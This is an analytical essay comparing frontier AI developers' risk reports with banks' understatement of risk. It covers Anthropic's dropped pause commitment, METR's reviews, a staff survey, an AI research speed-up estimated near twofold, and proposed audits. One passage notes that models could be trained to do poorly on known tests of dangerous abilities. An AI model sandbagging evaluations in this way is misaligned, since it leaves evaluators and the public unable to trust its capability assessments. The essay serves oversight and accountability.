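This fits the prediction that a developer will act more concerned about risk than its reports suggest. However, Anthropic disclosed both the classification and the extra protections, whereas the German banks' supervisors did not see the interest rates that suggested the banks had recognised more risk than they reported. A developer that openly adds a safety margin behaves more like a bank that voluntarily holds extra capital.

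The same article argues that thresholds push classifications towards "not crossed" even when developers don't intend to mislead. It is hard to prove that a model could help someone build a weapon nobody has built before, so if a developer needs proof before it declares a threshold crossed, every doubt favours a low classification. An intermediate warning level could reverse this, because a developer whose model reached it would need evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic and OpenAI in effect applied that standard in 2025.

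### Commitments that became weaker

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed it to pause, regardless of what other developers did, if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It then dropped that commitment.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It also said that the evidence on whether a model had crossed a threshold was more ambiguous than it had expected, and that a single company could hardly provide the strongest safeguards alone.

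Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's earlier framework contained a similar exception, so its commitment to pause was never unconditional.

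A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one developer's restraint prevents less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But a bank can't lower its minimum capital ratio because a competitor is holding too little, and these clauses could lead several developers to weaken their safeguards because one was careless. Each developer also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, although it usually knows less about the rival's models than about its own.

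Anthropic changed its commitment when its models were nearing levels at which it might have had to pause. A developer that wanted to avoid pausing would change its rules then, but so would one that sincerely found the rules unworkable, because it would only discover this when it tried to apply them. Anthropic's pretraining delay in November 2026 shows that it was still willing to slow down without the old commitment. The timing of the change is therefore weak evidence about motive, though it does show that a voluntary commitment may not last until the developer would have to slow down to keep it.

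A weaker commitment could make risk reports more honest. Colliard's model predicts that banks understate risk less when their capital requirements depend less on the risk they report. Similarly, a developer that no longer has to pause after reporting a high risk has less reason to understate it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings that month, although neither went above "low". Anthropic's models had also become more capable since February, so the higher ratings may have nothing to do with the weaker commitment.

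One of those changes corrected an earlier mistake. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model, had a gap that it hadn't noticed for eleven months. Its previous rating for known chemical and biological weapons had therefore been too low. This counts as understatement under the definition used for banks, but because Anthropic was willing to disclose it, it seems to have been an honest error.

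A week before that report, Anthropic had loosened another safeguard. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%. Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms: Fable, which is for general use and refuses some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards.

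Anthropic said it made the change because too many of the blocks had stopped harmless requests. It kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. The 85% figure counts blocked requests, most of which may have been harmless, so it doesn't measure whether the model became more dangerous. A better test would compare how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change.

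In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to treat their thresholds as flexible in both directions. They would change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crossed it but seemed harmless, and they would act as if a model had crossed it if the model was obviously risky. Mowshowitz would still prefer developers to honour a threshold when they think it shouldn't count. Otherwise the safeguards depend on the developer's judgement in the cases the threshold was supposed to settle.

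### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined the evidence for Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Earlier models had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

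The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it. A bank couldn't calculate a useful risk weight from a probability of default reported only as "below 50%". METR recommended adding a lower option, such as a chance below 1%, or letting employees give any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

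Contacting only the employees who gave high answers could bias the result downward even if nobody pressured them. If employees misread the question equally often in both directions, rechecking only the high answers removes the mistakes that made the model look too capable but leaves those that made it look too weak. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, because the main question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording a minor problem and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard.

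METR also doubted that employees could judge accurately how much AI would help with their work. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, so a staff survey may not always understate what a model can do.

METR found Anthropic's estimate weakly supported but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

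The survey fits the predictions about judgement and the choice of tests fairly well. When the older tests could no longer show that a model was safe, Anthropic replaced them with a method that gave more weight to its own employees' opinions. But a developer with no wish to understate risk would also have had to replace those tests. Developers could make it easier to tell whether they are understating risk by announcing the replacement test, and the result that would count as crossing the threshold, before they test the new model.

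### A speed-up of nearly two

The disagreement in August 2026 concerned a numerical threshold, which makes it easier to compare with the bank studies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the rule. A model crosses the threshold when Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

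In its public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up due to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

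This is the closest AI parallel so far to a bank that charges for more risk than it reports. The public statement was accurate in that it matched Anthropic's private best estimate, but readers didn't learn how much doubt there was. Anthropic also gave METR both versions, which a company trying to hide the difference would be unlikely to do.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR accepted Anthropic's overall view of the danger in both reviews, but in August it questioned the company's answer about the threshold, on which Anthropic's own rules depended. This fits the prediction about thresholds.

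Anthropic's motive was probably weaker than a bank's, though. Its February report said that if it became less confident about this risk, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. If crossing the threshold had a similar consequence in August, a lower estimate would have saved Anthropic some work and perhaps some unwelcome attention, but not months of delay. A single estimate just below a threshold also doesn't show bunching, which is a pattern across many estimates.

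METR separately estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

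| METR's estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

These figures leave a developer a lot of discretion. The academic credit-risk models that Colliard cites differed by 18% in the capital they implied, while the highest of METR's alternative estimates is more than 2.5 times the lowest. Anthropic could have defended a figure above or below two.

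METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Counting only that share would reduce a speed-up of 1.9 to about 1.7, clearly below two. But according to Cotra, the rule requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, concludes from the assessment's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

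Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing confidential information that would help other developers move faster. This reason is credible because the missing evidence concerned how Anthropic speeds up its research, but removing that evidence would also make it harder to detect an estimate that was too low.

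Anthropic made its most cautious statement in early November, in the filing for its public share offering. Cotra quotes the company as writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This caution while raising money is only slight evidence against the prediction that financial pressure leads developers to play down risk. A company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a share offering, investors may welcome rapid progress, and Anthropic's research had had another three months to speed up. No one has tested the prediction across developers.

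### The biology threshold in November 2026

Later in November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths.

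Each task had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overstated how new its ideas were and cited barely relevant research.

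Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold, but wants to know what result would have counted as crossing it. The time the model appeared to save rose by nearly 80%, yet its classification stayed the same. That classification may well be right, because producing an unworkable plan faster isn't very dangerous. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how close the model came, and nobody could test whether Anthropic's results bunch just below CB-2.

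Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before the model's release. If each new model is only moderately better than the last, a developer can easily justify the same classification each time, but the accumulated improvements may matter at some point. A bank that grades a slowly weakening company once a year can make a similar mistake, but the company's default eventually exposes it.

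Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 remained below the automated research threshold. The company reached this conclusion within days of METR's estimate that its progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz, an informed critic, accepted one of the company's two decisions about this model and rejected the other, so a general verdict on a developer's honesty isn't very useful.

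### Which bank remedies could carry over

Supervisors exposed differences between banks by asking them all to rate the same borrowers. An AI version would apply the same tests to every developer's models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a step towards this. It describes a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without permission. METR examined all four companies over the same month, so differences in reviewers' standards should matter less than when each company assesses itself.

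If all developers use the same tests, they may converge on the expected answer, a weakness that Plosser and Santos identified in comparisons between banks. Developers could also train their models to do well on a known test, or to do poorly on a known test for dangerous abilities. Evaluators would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often, which would make results from different years harder to compare.

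A limit that doesn't depend on the developer's own estimate, such as a compulsory waiting period, would avoid this problem, as the output floor does for banks. Regulators could also require certain safeguards for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is probably easier to verify than a model's autonomy. Such a rule would burden some harmless models and become outdated as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

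Newsday reports that an executive order signed by President Trump lets US officials spend up to a month checking a leading AI model for national security threats before its release. Developers can decline, and those with the most to gain from a low risk estimate would have the strongest reason to do so, unless refusing would embarrass them more than the examination would.

Developers are closer to adopting outside audits than any other bank remedy. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies agreed with Trump on standards that included independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to computer systems (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

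The agreement set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' behaviour. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

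Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The standards due in January are also internal, so an auditor could end up checking a company against the company's own rules.

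How the audits are set up will matter more than their deadlines. Mariathasan and Merrouche linked smaller falls in risk weights to strong external audits, which included a duty to report misconduct to the supervisor. Without such a duty, an auditor that the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, apart from free use of the company's models.

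METR also became more independent of Anthropic over the year. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's whole review, but never did. By the autumn, it could only remove confidential information, and METR could tell readers when it had done so. The new auditors would need at least that much freedom. They would also need access to private drafts, because METR compared Anthropic's public and private reports and found that the public one left out a doubt.
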